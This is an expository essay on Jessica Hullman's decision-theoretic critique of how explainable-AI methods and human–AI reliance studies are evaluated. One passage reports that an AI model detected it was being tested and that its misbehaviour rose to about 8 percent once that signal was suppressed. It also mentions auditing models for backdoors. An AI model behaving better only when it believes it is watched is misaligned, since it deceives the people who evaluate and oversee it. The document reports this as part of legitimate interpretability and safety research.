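# Jessica Hullman's critique of explainable AI and how explanations are evaluated

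## What Hullman says is wrong with explainable AI

Explainable AI is the research field that develops methods for telling people how a machine-learning model reached an output. In this literature, an explanation is the information such a method gives a person, often a list of the inputs that mattered most to a prediction. Interpretability is the wider effort to understand models, including the computations inside them. Researchers have proposed explanations for doctors who consult risk scores, people who want to know why a bank refused them a loan, and engineers trying to repair a model.

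Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, studies how people use data and statistical models to reason and make decisions, and how to communicate uncertainty to them. Much of this work draws on statistical decision theory, the mathematics of making good choices when some relevant fact is unknown. In blog posts since 2023, and in papers with Ziyang Guo, Berk Ustun, Jason Hartline and others, Hullman has argued that researchers in explainable AI rarely decide what an explanation is for, and so cannot tell whether it works.

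### What the explanations look like

Suppose a physician must decide whether to order a biopsy, using the patient's record, a chest X-ray, and a model that outputs a 70 percent risk of disease. SHAP, a popular method, would add feature-importance scores. It starts from the model's average output over all patients, say 40 percent, and divides the 30-point difference among the inputs: perhaps 20 for a shadow on the lung, 15 for years of smoking, and minus 5 for the patient's age. LIME produces similar scores by making many slightly altered copies of the patient's data, running the model on each, fitting a weighted sum to the outputs, and using the weights as the scores.

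A saliency map colours the X-ray, most brightly over the pixels that most affected the output. Example-based methods show other patients, such as the most similar one with the same label from the model, or the most similar one with the opposite label. Sparse autoencoders come from mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a neural network. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the first one's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large set, and researchers then try to name each feature. The physician might learn that the most active features for this X-ray were "fluid at the base of the lung" and "image from a portable scanner".

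All of these displays describe the model, so they mostly help indirectly with the physician's question about the patient. For example, the physician might notice that the model relied on the type of scanner and decide to trust its output less.

### The complaints

Hullman's most general complaint is that the field treats explanations as ends in themselves. In *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* (2025), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, Hullman describes a recurring pattern in which a method becomes popular and critics then show that it is easy to fool or that the people relying on it misread it. In *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025), Guo, Ustun and Hullman call on anyone who proposes a method to name the decision, or class of decisions, that it will improve and to say how people would have to use it to get that improvement.

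A survey of the literature partly bears this out. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, had a language model answer yes-or-no questions about 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. By that count 77 percent of the papers proposed a new method, and 11 percent contained a formal definition of what explanation should achieve. Yet 76 percent demonstrated or discussed some downstream impact, so it would be unfair to say that authors never think of uses. What they seldom do is try the explanations on people. Only 11 percent of the papers included a user study, while 56 percent claimed to test faithfulness. (The survey left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common.)

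Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model computes, whether or not it helps anyone. A typical test removes the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and checks that the output changes. Hullman considers this a stand-in for what matters, along with two other common measures: users' ratings of how clear or trustworthy an explanation seems, and their success at guessing the model's output. Guo and colleagues call properties such as faithfulness neither necessary nor sufficient for improving people's understanding. A faithful saliency map may not help a radiologist if it marks a lesion she had already found. A plain statement of how often the model errs doesn't describe how the model works, but it may be more useful to a doctor who has information about the patient that the model lacks.

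Moshkovitz and colleagues disagree with Hullman about whether explanations need to be faithful. They hold that an explanation that claims to reflect a model must usually be consistent with it, except when a user only wants to know whether to rely on one particular output. The two positions are closer than they sound, because a false explanation misdescribes the model even if it helps the user, and a faithfulness score doesn't measure whether a true explanation improves biopsy decisions.

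In Hullman's view, even testing explanations on people doesn't show whether they work unless someone has worked out how much they could have helped. If physicians do no better with saliency maps than without them, the maps may be useless. But the physicians may already have been reading X-rays about as well as anyone could, or the X-rays may contain little information about the disease. The physicians may also have been trying above all not to miss a case, while the researchers measured plain accuracy. Any of these could produce the same disappointing average, so nobody can tell whether the method or the task was at fault.

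### From the 2023 post to the 2026 essay

In a December 2023 blog post, written after the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, Hullman doubted the whole enterprise of explainable AI, calling the technical work more of an academic exercise than a real attempt to bring people's expectations into line with what models can do. Hullman also criticized studies of users, many of which define "appropriate reliance" as agreeing with the AI when it is right and disagreeing when it is wrong. Hullman pointed out to a reader that, under this definition, a person who correctly judges that the AI is more likely than they are to be right, and follows it, would count as over-reliant if the AI happened to be wrong.

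A workshop talk by the machine-learning theorist Ulrike von Luxburg prompted the post. By Hullman's account, von Luxburg distinguished adversarial settings from cooperative ones. A lender that refuses a loan is in an adversarial setting. It has little reason to reveal its real grounds, because applicants could then look for the smallest change that would reverse the model's decision. SHAP and LIME often give different explanations of the same prediction, and small changes in a model's training can alter either explanation. The lender can therefore choose an explanation that is faithful by some definition but hides what matters, and laws that guarantee a right to explanation do not prevent this.

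In a cooperative setting, both sides want an accurate explanation, and the obstacle is mathematical. SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory, which credits each input with its average contribution over all the orders in which the inputs could be revealed to the model. For example, a model might calculate a patient's risk from two inputs, smoking and a lung shadow, each equal to 1 if present and 0 if absent, with an input treated as absent until it is revealed. If the risk score is ½ × smoking + ½ × shadow, a patient with both factors scores 1, and each input gets a credit of ½, which describes the model exactly. If the score is instead smoking × shadow, neither factor matters without the other. When smoking is revealed first, it adds 0 and the shadow then adds 1. When the shadow is revealed first, the credits are reversed, so each input again averages ½. The physician sees the same two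 numbers for both models, even though a patient with only one factor would score ½ under the first and 0 under the second.

The fix is to report interactions too. Luxburg presented an extension, n-Shapley values, which adds a term for every pair of inputs, every triple, and so on up to groups of size n. The terms always sum to the model's output. If n is at least as large as the largest interaction in the model, they recover the model exactly, as a sum of separate functions of inputs and groups of inputs. Statisticians call such a sum a generalized additive model and regard it as readable when the groups are small. But 20 inputs already produce 190 pairs, 1,140 triples and more than a million groups in all, and deep networks commonly take far more than 20 inputs. Exact recovery is therefore useful for simple models, which need little explanation. A complicated model's exact explanation has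 too many terms to read, so a readable explanation has to average over an enormous number of interactions.

This is a strong argument against mistaking a short list of scores for a complete account of a deep network, but it does not show that the list is useless for making decisions. In 2023 Hullman acknowledged that explanations might have some value if they led to better decisions, however meaningless in themselves, but asked "who would want to dock their research program on such shaky footing?" By 2025 Guo, Ustun and Hullman had taken this approach. They value an explanation by the improvement in decisions that it makes possible, and supply the measurements that Hullman had found missing in the 2023 post. Hullman's 2026 essay, *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, extends the proposal to mechanistic interpretability. Its tone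 is milder, as Hullman credits curiosity about the insides of models with producing new ways to study them and mainly criticizes the looseness of the tests.

### What the experiments found

The best-known experimental support for the complaint about stand-ins, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues' *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), predates all of these posts. Participants saw 24 photographs of meals, and a simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients in each. The AI was right 75% of the time. Its explanations either showed four similar meals or listed the ingredients it had recognised. In the first experiment, 183 participants guessed the AI's answer, a common proxy for understanding. In the second, 102 participants, most of whom had the AI's advice, judged the meals themselves.

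Participants' preferences reversed between the two tasks. Of those guessing the AI's answer, 62 percent preferred the AI that showed similar plates, while 63 percent of those making real judgements with explanations preferred the one that listed ingredients. Their preferences also didn't match their performance. When the AI was wrong, people who saw similar plates answered correctly 63 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for those who saw ingredients. This is good evidence against using ratings and guessing games as substitutes for the real task, although it comes from a single task done by paid online workers.

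The study is not evidence that explanations fail. Participants who received advice with explanations were right 74 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for those who received advice alone and 46 percent for those with no AI. One weakness of this comparison is that only 19 people received advice alone. Anyone who accepted every recommendation would have been right 75 percent of the time.

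For the broader claim that explanations seldom improve decisions, Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis "of 370 studies". That meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), actually collected 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Whether the AI came with an explanation made no significant difference to either figure. However, the experiments with explanations used different tasks and participants from those without, so comparing them cannot isolate what an explanation adds to advice, as Buçinca's control group could. The lack of a significant difference also does not rule out a real one.

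Later findings are less negative but harder to summarise. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 papers and recorded whether participants learned the right answer after each case. When participants had explanations but no such feedback, people working with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.31 standard deviations. With both explanations and feedback, they did better by an estimated 0.30, though the range of uncertainty included zero. Only ten of the papers gave feedback, and none varied it experimentally. In a new analysis of 420 papers on generative AI, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found that people gained more from AI that gave explanations than from AI that did not, but they too warn that the association may reflect other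 features of the experiments.

The claim that explanations do not help has weaker support than Guo and colleagues' sentence implies, but the complaint about uninterpretable results has stronger support. If the apparent effect of an explanation changes sign depending on whether participants could learn from their mistakes, then a result that does not account for the task is little evidence about the method.

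### The case for faithful explanations, and Hullman's reply

Many researchers would reject the premise that an explanation must improve somebody's decision. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) regard interpretability as a science of neural networks, comparable to the natural sciences, because the algorithms that networks learn are not designed and have to be discovered. They treat faithfulness as the goal itself and applications as secondary. To be faithful, an explanation's intermediate steps should match the model's internal activity layer by layer, since two algorithms can produce the same outputs by different means.

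There are also practical arguments for this view. An auditor looking for a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, may never find the trigger by testing outputs, and needs a true account of the mechanism. Useful discoveries also tend to come before their uses. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, give the example of a 2021 study that described certain layers of language models as a memory of keys and values. The study recommended no action, but other researchers later used its description to build methods for editing a model's stored facts. If every paper had to name in advance the decision it would inform, the study would have counted as a failure.

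A reader of Hullman's 2025 post raised a different objection, that people may deserve an explanation out of respect, even if it makes their decisions worse by the official measure. For example, a loan officer might learn that a model rejected an applicant because being transgender makes the applicant's job less secure. The officer might then grant the loan anyway, and be right to. Hullman agreed that explanations can have value when the formal statement of the decision leaves out something important. But she doubted that this excuses much existing research, in which researchers struggle to state clear goals even where optimisation seems appropriate.

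Hullman has a good answer to the argument from audits. An audit is a decision, because the auditor must choose whether to flag the model without knowing some fact about it. Researchers can test understanding in the same way, by asking the auditor for the probability that the model is faulty and scoring the answer for accuracy. Researchers who do not want to commit to one use can evaluate a whole class of decisions together. Hullman's answer does not cover cases like the 2021 one, where nobody could yet have said which decision was at stake. Moshkovitz and colleagues, whose criticism of the field otherwise resembles Hullman's, exempt research that aims mainly at scientific understanding. Hullman's argument is also strongest against papers that promise to help someone.

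Some interpretability researchers have independently reached similar conclusions. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and would instead work on problems that bear on the safety of advanced AI. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, judging them by how closely they reproduced a model's internal activity with few features, and concluded that it had learned far more from trying them on concrete tasks. For example, it had expected classifiers built on these features to perform better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. The team calls such tasks proxy tasks, but it uses the term in nearly the opposite sense to Buçinca, to mean objective tests of progress towards a real goal. Orgad and colleagues also want researchers to judge interpretability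 by the actions it makes possible, and they rate work by how concretely it specifies an action and how well it validates the result.

Hullman argues that the proposals to test explanations on concrete tasks are not strict enough, because they don't define what makes a task concrete. One reader made the opposite objection to the DeepMind team, that Newton could not have forecast the uses of mechanics before inventing it. Hullman's example is an auditor who uses sparse-autoencoder features to detect whether a model's training data included toxic comments. This could describe many different tasks, depending on what the auditor sees, how the researchers score the answers and how many models were trained on toxic comments. If nine in ten were, an auditor who flags every model without looking at any features is right 90 percent of the time, and even a perfect explanation could add only ten percentage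 points.

The complaint is a little unfair to Orgad and colleagues, whose checklist includes criteria for success. A method should beat standard alternatives such as prompting, work across settings, and avoid damaging the model's other abilities. But these criteria compare methods with each other without establishing how much improvement is possible, so a reader cannot tell whether a small gain is most of what the task allows or only a fraction of it.

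Hullman's framework may not cover everything the pragmatists do. The DeepMind team's leading example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which detected when Anthropic was testing it. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted the model's internal signal for "this is a test", its rate of misbehaviour in the tests rose from zero to about 8 percent. They used knowledge of the model's internals to change the model rather than to inform a person making a choice. Hullman suggests that for such work the unknown fact could be whether an intervention succeeds. That would give researchers a definite outcome to score, but the score would reflect the explanation and the intervention together.

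## Stating the decision an explanation should improve

Researchers have to state a decision before they can measure whether an explanation improves it. Guo and colleagues state decisions in a standard form from statistical decision theory, and their main example is a physician deciding whether to order a biopsy.

### The biopsy problem

The state is the unknown fact that the quality of the physician's choice depends on, here whether the patient has the disease. The actions are to order the biopsy or not. The scoring rule assigns a number to each pairing of action and state. A biopsy scores 1 if it finds disease and 0 if it doesn't. Not ordering one scores 0.5 either way, because without a biopsy nobody learns whether the patient is ill. The signal is everything the physician sees before she chooses: the X-ray, the patient's record, the model's risk score, and perhaps an explanation of that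 score.

If the probability of disease is *p*, ordering a biopsy has an expected score of *p*, and not ordering one has a score of 0.5. The physician should therefore order a biopsy whenever she has good reason to believe the risk is above 50 percent.

What counts as a good reason to order the biopsy depends on the information model, which is the joint probability distribution of signals and states over the cases used for evaluation. Researchers estimate it from past patients with known diagnoses. It gives the share of patients with a particular signal who are ill, which may differ from the risk the AI model predicts. If the AI model predicts a 70 percent risk for 100 patients and only 40 of them have the disease, a physician who sees only that prediction should not order the biopsy.

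A decision problem consists of states, actions, a scoring rule and an information model. Changing any of them can change the best action. For a patient with a 30 percent chance of disease, skipping the biopsy is right under the rule above, since it scores 0.5 and a biopsy has an expected score of 0.3. A hospital that worries more about missed disease might lower the score for no biopsy to 0.2, which would make the biopsy the better choice for the same patient with the same X-ray.

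Other uses of explanations fit the same form. Someone refused a loan may want an explanation to help them decide whether to change something and reapply. The state could be whether a given change, such as paying off a credit card, would get the loan approved. The actions are the possible changes, including none, and the score is the value of the loan, if approved, minus the effort spent. For a developer debugging a model, the state is the set of correct labels for new test cases, the action is the revised model, and the score is the share of cases it labels correctly. The developer's signal includes the old model's predictions on those cases and explanations of those predictions. The possible actions include every model the developer could build, so the best one is much harder to work out than in the biopsy problem.

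### What participants need to know

In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) propose testing any study that finds fault with people's choices by asking whether a perfectly rational participant could have worked out the best action from what the researchers provided. Participants would need to know the possible states and actions, the scoring rule, and enough of the information model to judge how likely each state is.

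One of their examples is an imaginary study of booking flights. Participants see details of 20 flights and a model's prediction of whether each will be late. They start with $10 and lose 50 cents whenever they book a late flight or pass up a punctual one. The researchers tell them that the model is right 80 percent of the time, but not how common delays are. They also show a confidence figure without making clear what it is the probability of. Participants who also get explanations follow wrong predictions more often, and the researchers conclude that explanations cause over-reliance.

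The best action could depend on the missing delay rate. If 10 flights in 100 are late, and the model flags 5 of them along with 15 punctual ones, it is right about 80 flights. Only a quarter of the flagged flights are late, so participants should book them anyway. If 50 flights are late, and the model flags 40 of them along with 10 punctual ones, it is also right about 80 flights. But four in five flagged flights are now late, so participants should avoid them. Someone who knows only that the model is 80 percent accurate cannot tell which case applies.

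Leaving out the scoring rule causes a similar problem. If researchers just ask physicians to do their best, some will order a biopsy at a 30 percent risk because they fear missing a case, and others will wait until the risk is 60 percent. Scoring everyone by the 0.5 rule then penalizes the cautious physicians for choices that may have been the best ones for their goal. Researchers can't tell how much of the average shortfall comes from poor judgement and how much from different goals. In a blog post on an earlier draft, Hullman called this "heterogeneity by design".

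Some researchers leave such details out on purpose, reasoning that people outside the laboratory also rely on their own goals and experience. Hullman and colleagues reply that people have different goals in an experiment than in their own lives, so responses based on varying guesses about what the researchers want don't represent real behaviour. If participants' own knowledge matters, researchers can ask for their judgement before showing the AI's advice and treat that judgement as part of the signal.

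A study can give complete instructions and still not be worthwhile. In another of their imaginary experiments, participants earn money if their candidate wins a simulated election, and the researchers rank forecast displays by how much a close race changes participants' willingness to vote. But the participants' votes don't affect the simulation. If the researchers explained this and attached a cost to voting, anyone who understood would never vote, so the experiment would measure only participants' confusion.

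The test still allows some conclusions from badly specified studies. A randomised experiment can show that people with an explanation were more accurate than people without one, though it can't show that the people without one decided badly.

### Measuring beliefs as well as actions

When participants have a well-defined problem, researchers can ask where they went wrong. A physician might assume the wrong base rate of disease, misread the display, combine the two badly, or reach the right probability and then choose the wrong action. Asking her for the probability helps distinguish the last error from the others, but only if the scoring rewards an honest answer.

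Some scores reward her for misreporting what she believes. Suppose researchers pay her a dollar minus the distance between her reported probability and the outcome, counting illness as 1 and health as 0. If she believes the risk is 70 percent, she can expect 58 cents for saying so and 70 cents for saying 100 percent. If the researchers instead subtract the square of the distance, her honest report earns 79 cents on average and the exaggerated one still earns 70. A scoring rule is proper if no other report has a higher expected score than the honest one.

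Researchers can turn any scoring rule for actions into a proper one for beliefs. They take the reported probability, find the best action for it, and score that action. In the biopsy problem, a report above 50 percent scores 1 if the patient is ill and 0 if not, while a report below 50 percent scores 0.5 either way. The physician can't raise her expected score by misreporting her belief, but 51 percent and 99 percent score the same, so she has no reason to be precise. The squared rule gives her a reason, and researchers who use it to collect beliefs can later work out which action each belief would justify under other scoring rules, such as the hospital's stricter one.

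In practice, people's actions do not always match their beliefs. In a 2021 experiment by Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton, participants estimated the probability that a defendant would be re-arrested and also predicted yes or no. No fixed rule connected their probabilities to their predictions. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, put both tasks on the same scale and found that people did better at estimating probabilities.

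### The review of 46 studies

To see how often published research passes their test, Hullman and colleagues randomly sampled 46 studies from a survey of experiments on AI-assisted decisions, most of them published between 2018 and 2021. Two of the three authors divided the studies between them and discussed the difficult ones. They recorded whether the task had a correct answer, whether the researchers drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, and whether participants had enough information to find the best action. They also recorded how the researchers paid participants and whether the payment rule matched the rule for scoring answers.

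Seven studies dealt only with perceptions or matters of taste, such as how fair an algorithm seemed or how much people liked its music recommendations. The other 39 found some fault with people's decisions. Ten of those 39 (26 percent) gave participants a well-defined problem, though three of the ten did so only in some conditions. Another 25 did not, and four reported too little detail to tell.

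In 25 of the 39 studies, the researchers also judged answers by a different rule from the one that determined participants' rewards, and in 14 everyone received a flat fee. By the published coding, only four studies both gave every participant a well-defined problem and used the same rule to judge and reward answers. Some researchers told participants how accurate the model had been in earlier tests, then showed them cases on which its accuracy was different. Others treated 100 percent accuracy as the target when even someone who used the information perfectly could not have reached it.

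Buçinca, Lin and colleagues' experiment with photographs of meals is one of the 25 without a well-defined problem. Its main finding still holds, because comparing a guessing game with a real task doesn't require knowing the best possible answer. But the experiment can't show that participants were wrong to follow the AI as often as they did.

The exact count depends on judgement. According to Hullman's post, the earlier draft found 6 well-defined problems among 35 studies, also from a sample of 46. The coders were also lenient in accepting a flat fee as a clear scoring rule, since it gives participants no reason to prefer one answer to another. Either count supports the complaint, at least for research up to 2021.

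### When relying on AI is appropriate

Researchers still use the definition of appropriate reliance that Hullman criticised in 2023, which is accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts every switch from a correct initial answer to the AI's wrong one as over-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, also defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice.

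Suppose a physician and a model disagree about 100 patients. Sixty have clear X-rays, and the model is right about 48 of them. Forty have blurred X-rays, and the physician is right about 32 of them. If she has no other way of telling who is right, her best policy is to follow the model on clear X-rays and her own judgment on blurred ones, which gives 80 correct decisions. Following the model is the right choice for every patient with a clear X-ray, even the 12 it gets wrong, because she can't tell in advance which those are. Yet the usual definition would label 12 of her decisions over-reliance and 8 under-reliance, even though she made the best use of the information she had.

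Fok and Weld (2023) make the same objection in their paper *In Search of Verifiability*. They call the usual approach outcome-graded and prefer a strategy-graded one, in which people should defer to the AI when they can expect it to do better than they would.

Guo, Wu and colleagues, including Hartline and Hullman, turn this idea into a measurement. They define a person's reliance level as the share of disagreements in which she goes with the AI. The appropriate level is the share under the best policy, which is 60 percent in the example. They then divide the loss from falling short of the best policy into two parts.

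Suppose the physician follows the model on 50 of the clear X-rays and 20 of the blurred ones, choosing at random within each group. She can expect 62 correct decisions. If she still followed it 70 times but chose the best 70 patients, she could expect 74, while the best policy gives 80. The drop from 80 to 74 is her reliance loss, which comes from following the model too often. The drop from 74 to 62 is her discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong patients. To compare studies, the authors divide each loss by the most that combining the two judgements could add. Always following the model would give 56 correct decisions, so the most that could be added is 24, and the physician's losses are 25 and 50 percent of that.

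Telling the physician how accurate the model is overall might reduce the first loss, but to reduce the second, discrimination loss, she needs to know which cases the model handles well. In a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, people answered law-school admission questions with an AI's advice, and the researchers suspected that over-reliance had stopped explanations from helping. Guo, Wu and colleagues reanalyzed the experiment and found that participants did follow the AI too often, but that this lowered their scores only slightly. Most of their loss was discrimination loss. The main calculation in the reanalysis overstates the best possible score, which inflates that loss, but they report that a more cautious estimate led to the same conclusions.

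The method works only when researchers know what the person would have decided alone and the final choice is between that answer and the AI's. It doesn't apply, for example, when someone estimating a house price settles on a figure between the two. Researchers also can't tell from discrimination loss whether the physician misjudged the model's ability or her own.

### A change of score in fraud detection

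A study from outside Hullman's group shows how much can depend on the scoring rule. In 2021, Jesus and colleagues reported that explanations made three professional fraud analysts more accurate at reviewing online purchases. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2024), Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues ran a new version with the same analysts. They scored the analysts by accuracy, which counts every mistake equally, and also by the money their mistakes would cost. Approving a fraudulent $100 order counted as a $300 loss, to allow for fees, penalties and the further fraud it might attract. Declining a genuine $100 order counted as an $80 loss, since the customer may pay another way.

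When the analysts saw the model's risk score, their accuracy rose from 77 to 82 percent, but the money lost hardly changed, from 9.5 to 8.9 percent of possible revenue. The risk score had mainly reduced false alarms, the cheaper kind of mistake. Adding explanations improved neither measure. Two of the three explanation methods slowed the analysts by about 15 seconds per purchase, and explanations that listed randomly chosen features did about as well as real ones.

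The change of measure clearly altered the conclusion about the risk score, but the evidence that it altered the conclusion about explanations is weaker. The new study also used the real proportion of fraud (15 percent instead of 50), let analysts refer doubtful purchases to a senior colleague, and had larger samples. Since explanations didn't raise accuracy this time either, the money-based measure can't fully explain the different result.

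### Decisions that resist a score

The approach assumes that somebody can say what a good outcome is worth and has past cases to learn from. In the October 2025 blog post *Separating the whack from the chaff in critiques of decision theory*, Hullman responds to the complaint that people often can't agree on a score. If they disagree about its weights, researchers can compare results under several scoring rules. If nobody can define a correct answer at all, Hullman agrees that decision theory is the wrong tool, but adds that nobody should then grade the decisions by looser standards either.

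The first reply works well for the biopsy, where people disagree about whether to score "no biopsy" at 0.5 or 0.2. The second reply depends on Hullman's claim that anyone who evaluates decisions is in reality assuming some decision problem, whether or not they state it. A philosopher of science objected in the comments that this was a surprisingly simple kind of realism for a post that otherwise treats models as useful tools. Hullman conceded the point and admitted finding it hard not to see everything as a decision problem.

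Trying more scoring rules doesn't help when past cases are a poor guide. An investor choosing between start-ups that might transform an industry has few comparable cases, and so lacks an information model. Guo and colleagues accept in the closing section of the 2025 version of their paper that for some decisions both past data and any measure of utility are questionable. They suggest that explanations may play very different roles in those decisions, which they leave to future work.

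One reader of Hullman's 2025 post on explainable AI pointed out that a radiologist who is legally responsible for a diagnosis may refuse to use a model she can't question, however accurate it is. An explanation could do good by persuading her to use the model, even if it slightly worsened her decisions. The framework can account for this if researchers treat the choice to adopt the model as part of the decision and include radiologists who would otherwise not use it.

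It is less able to handle an objection to the October post. A reader argued that whoever makes a hard choice should feel responsible for the people who lose out, even if an AI could make the choice optimally. Hullman replied that this feeling may be part of some roles, such as caring for patients, but that it can conflict with efficiency and with reducing harm across a population, and that bureaucracies already make many decisions by rule. The reader answered that the point of responsibility was not to produce better decisions. For example, if an analysis sets the income limit for health-insurance subsidies, the officials who adopt that limit should be accountable for it even if it is the best one. A scoring rule could include a bonus for accountability, but that would treat accountability as one more benefit to trade against the others, which the reader rejected.

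The argument that explanations are owed out of respect has the same structure. Hullman's concession about misspecified decision problems applies when a loan officer overrules the model's rejection of a transgender applicant, because the score left out something the officer cares about. But the applicant may be entitled to the reason for the rejection even when the score is complete, and the concession doesn't address that possibility.

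## Calculating how much an explanation could add

Once researchers have stated a decision problem, they can calculate how much an explanation could improve decisions before showing it to anyone. Guo and colleagues do this by imagining an ideal agent who knows the information model exactly, works out the probability of each state from the signal, and takes the action with the highest expected score. Although no physician is like this, Hullman defends the ideal agent as an upper limit. She argues that researchers seldom know how limited a person's information or attention is, but can calculate what someone without those limits would achieve.

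### The benchmark and the baseline

The rational benchmark is the ideal agent's average score with a given signal. Write V for the signal, v for one of its possible values, a for an action, s for a state and u for the scoring rule. Then

R(V) = Σᵥ p(v) × maxₐ Σₛ p(s | v) × u(a, s)

For each value of the signal V, the agent averages each action's score over the possible states and picks the action with the highest average. The benchmark averages these highest scores, weighted by how often each value occurs, so it is the best average score anyone who sees only V can achieve.

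The prior-only baseline is the best score from treating every case alike:

R(∅) = maxₐ Σₛ p(s) × u(a, s)

If X stands for the features of the case, the theoretic value is R(X) − R(∅).

Suppose 100 patients have scans showing one of three patterns. Forty have pattern A, and 28 of them are ill. Ten have pattern B, and none is ill. Fifty have pattern C, and 2 are ill. Under the earlier rule (1 point for a biopsy that finds disease, 0.5 for no biopsy), ordering a biopsy for everyone averages 0.30 points per patient and ordering none averages 0.50, so the baseline is 0.50. An ideal agent who sees the scans orders biopsies only for pattern A. This earns 28 points from those patients and 30 from the other 60, so the benchmark is 0.58 and the theoretic value is 0.58 − 0.50 = 0.08.

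The calculation doesn't depend on the explanation, so a heatmap of random pixels has the same theoretic value, 0.08, as the best possible explanation. Guo and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because the first step is to establish whether any explanation could help with the task. If the scans hardly distinguished ill patients from healthy ones, a user study would waste money. But for the same reason, the theoretic value can't rank methods, and a developer can pass this check just by picking a task with informative features.

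Guo and colleagues suggest judging the theoretic value relative to the baseline, which here gives 16 percent. That percentage depends on an arbitrary choice of zero. Adding 1 to every score would change no decision, but it would raise the baseline to 1.50 and cut the figure to about 5 percent. It is more reliable to compare the theoretic value with the gain from perfect knowledge. An agent who knew which 30 patients were ill would score 0.65, which is 0.15 above the baseline, and the scans provide 0.08 of that gain.

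### Why an ideal agent gains nothing from the explanation

Suppose the model comes with a heatmap that lights up the same way for patterns A and B and stays dark for C. Of the 50 patients with a lit heatmap, 28 are ill, so an ideal agent who sees only the heatmap orders biopsies for all 50 and scores 0.53. Guo and colleagues call the gain of 0.03 over the baseline the explanation's independent value, and the remaining 0.05 its contextual value. If the agent also has the scan, the heatmap adds nothing, because the scan already shows which pattern the patient has.

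They prove that an explanation computed from the features and the model's prediction adds nothing for an ideal agent who already has both. The proof compares two such agents, only one of whom also gets the explanation. That agent can ignore the explanation, so it scores at least as well as the other. The other agent can work out the explanation for itself and copy any strategy that uses it, so their scores must be equal. By the same argument, the prediction adds nothing for an ideal agent who has all the inputs the model used.

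Guo and colleagues derive the result from a theorem that the statistician David Blackwell published in the early 1950s. One signal is a garbling of another if someone could produce it from the other without knowing the state, by discarding detail or adding random noise. Blackwell proved that a garbling never has a higher benchmark than the original, whatever the scoring rule. The heatmap is a garbling of the scan because it discards the difference between A and B. The theorem also covers LIME, because the randomness in its sampling is unrelated to whether the patient is ill.

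The result depends on the person having all the information the model had. If a model has processed ten years of records and the physician has only today's X-ray, an explanation that mentions an old heart attack gives her new information, as it would an ideal agent who had only the X-ray.

### How it can still help people

Guo and colleagues conclude that anyone who offers an explanation is assuming that the people who receive it are irrational. This is too strong in the everyday sense of the word. A physician isn't irrational if she doesn't know that 70 percent of patients with pattern A are ill because she hasn't seen the data.

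Their appendix describes several ways an agent can fall short of the ideal. A misinformed agent sees a blurred version of the features. A physician who can't tell A from B is no better off than someone with only the heatmap, and an explanation that showed her the difference could raise her score from 0.53 to 0.58. A misoptimizing agent has the right probabilities but doesn't reliably choose the best action. An explanation may help her judge whether the model is right, by letting her compare the features it highlights with what she knows about the disease, and so decide how much to rely on the prediction. An uninformed agent knows nothing about how features, predictions and disease are related, so she can't judge a heatmap. Only a direct statement about the disease, or about the chance that the prediction is correct, can help her.

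Hullman's 2025 post similarly contrasts explanations that give information about the state directly, such as the probability that a prediction is correct, with those that help indirectly, by "unlocking" information in the features. The no-added-value result makes this contrast less clear than it looks. Suppose the display showed each patient's calibrated risk, which is 70 percent for pattern A, 0 for B and 4 for C. An ideal agent with only these numbers would reach the full benchmark of 0.58. But if the numbers are computed from the scan, they, like the heatmap, add nothing for an ideal agent who has the scan.

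The contrast is therefore about how much the physician must already know, not about which explanations contain new information about the patient. To use the 70 percent, she only has to trust it and compare it with the 50 percent threshold. To use the heatmap, she has to know how often patients with a lit heatmap are ill, or look at the scan again and recognise the pattern. The calibrated risk gives her a piece of the information model, which the ideal agent is assumed to have and she lacks. That is a good reason to expect it to help more than the heatmap, but the reason depends on a view of what people know and find difficult, which the benchmark can't confirm.

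Economists have studied a related problem, in which a decision-maker can't understand the true model and must use a simpler one. According to *Explaining Models*, a simple approximation fitted by least squares is as good as understanding the true model if the decision-maker wants the best average result. If they want the best worst-case result, no explanation helps.

### What people's decisions already capture

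Physicians already get some information from the scan, so they don't start from the baseline. The human-complementary value is how much the ideal agent still gains from seeing the features when it already has the decisions people make without the explanation. If D stands for those decisions, the value is R(D, X) − R(D).

Suppose doctors without the explanation order biopsies for a random 20 of the 40 patients with pattern A and for nobody else. On average, 14 of the 20 will be ill, which gives an average score of 0.54. An ideal agent who saw only the doctors' decisions couldn't improve on them, since 70 percent of the patients they send for biopsy are ill, compared with 20 percent of the rest. If the agent also saw the scan, it would score 0.58, so the human-complementary value is 0.04, half the theoretic value.

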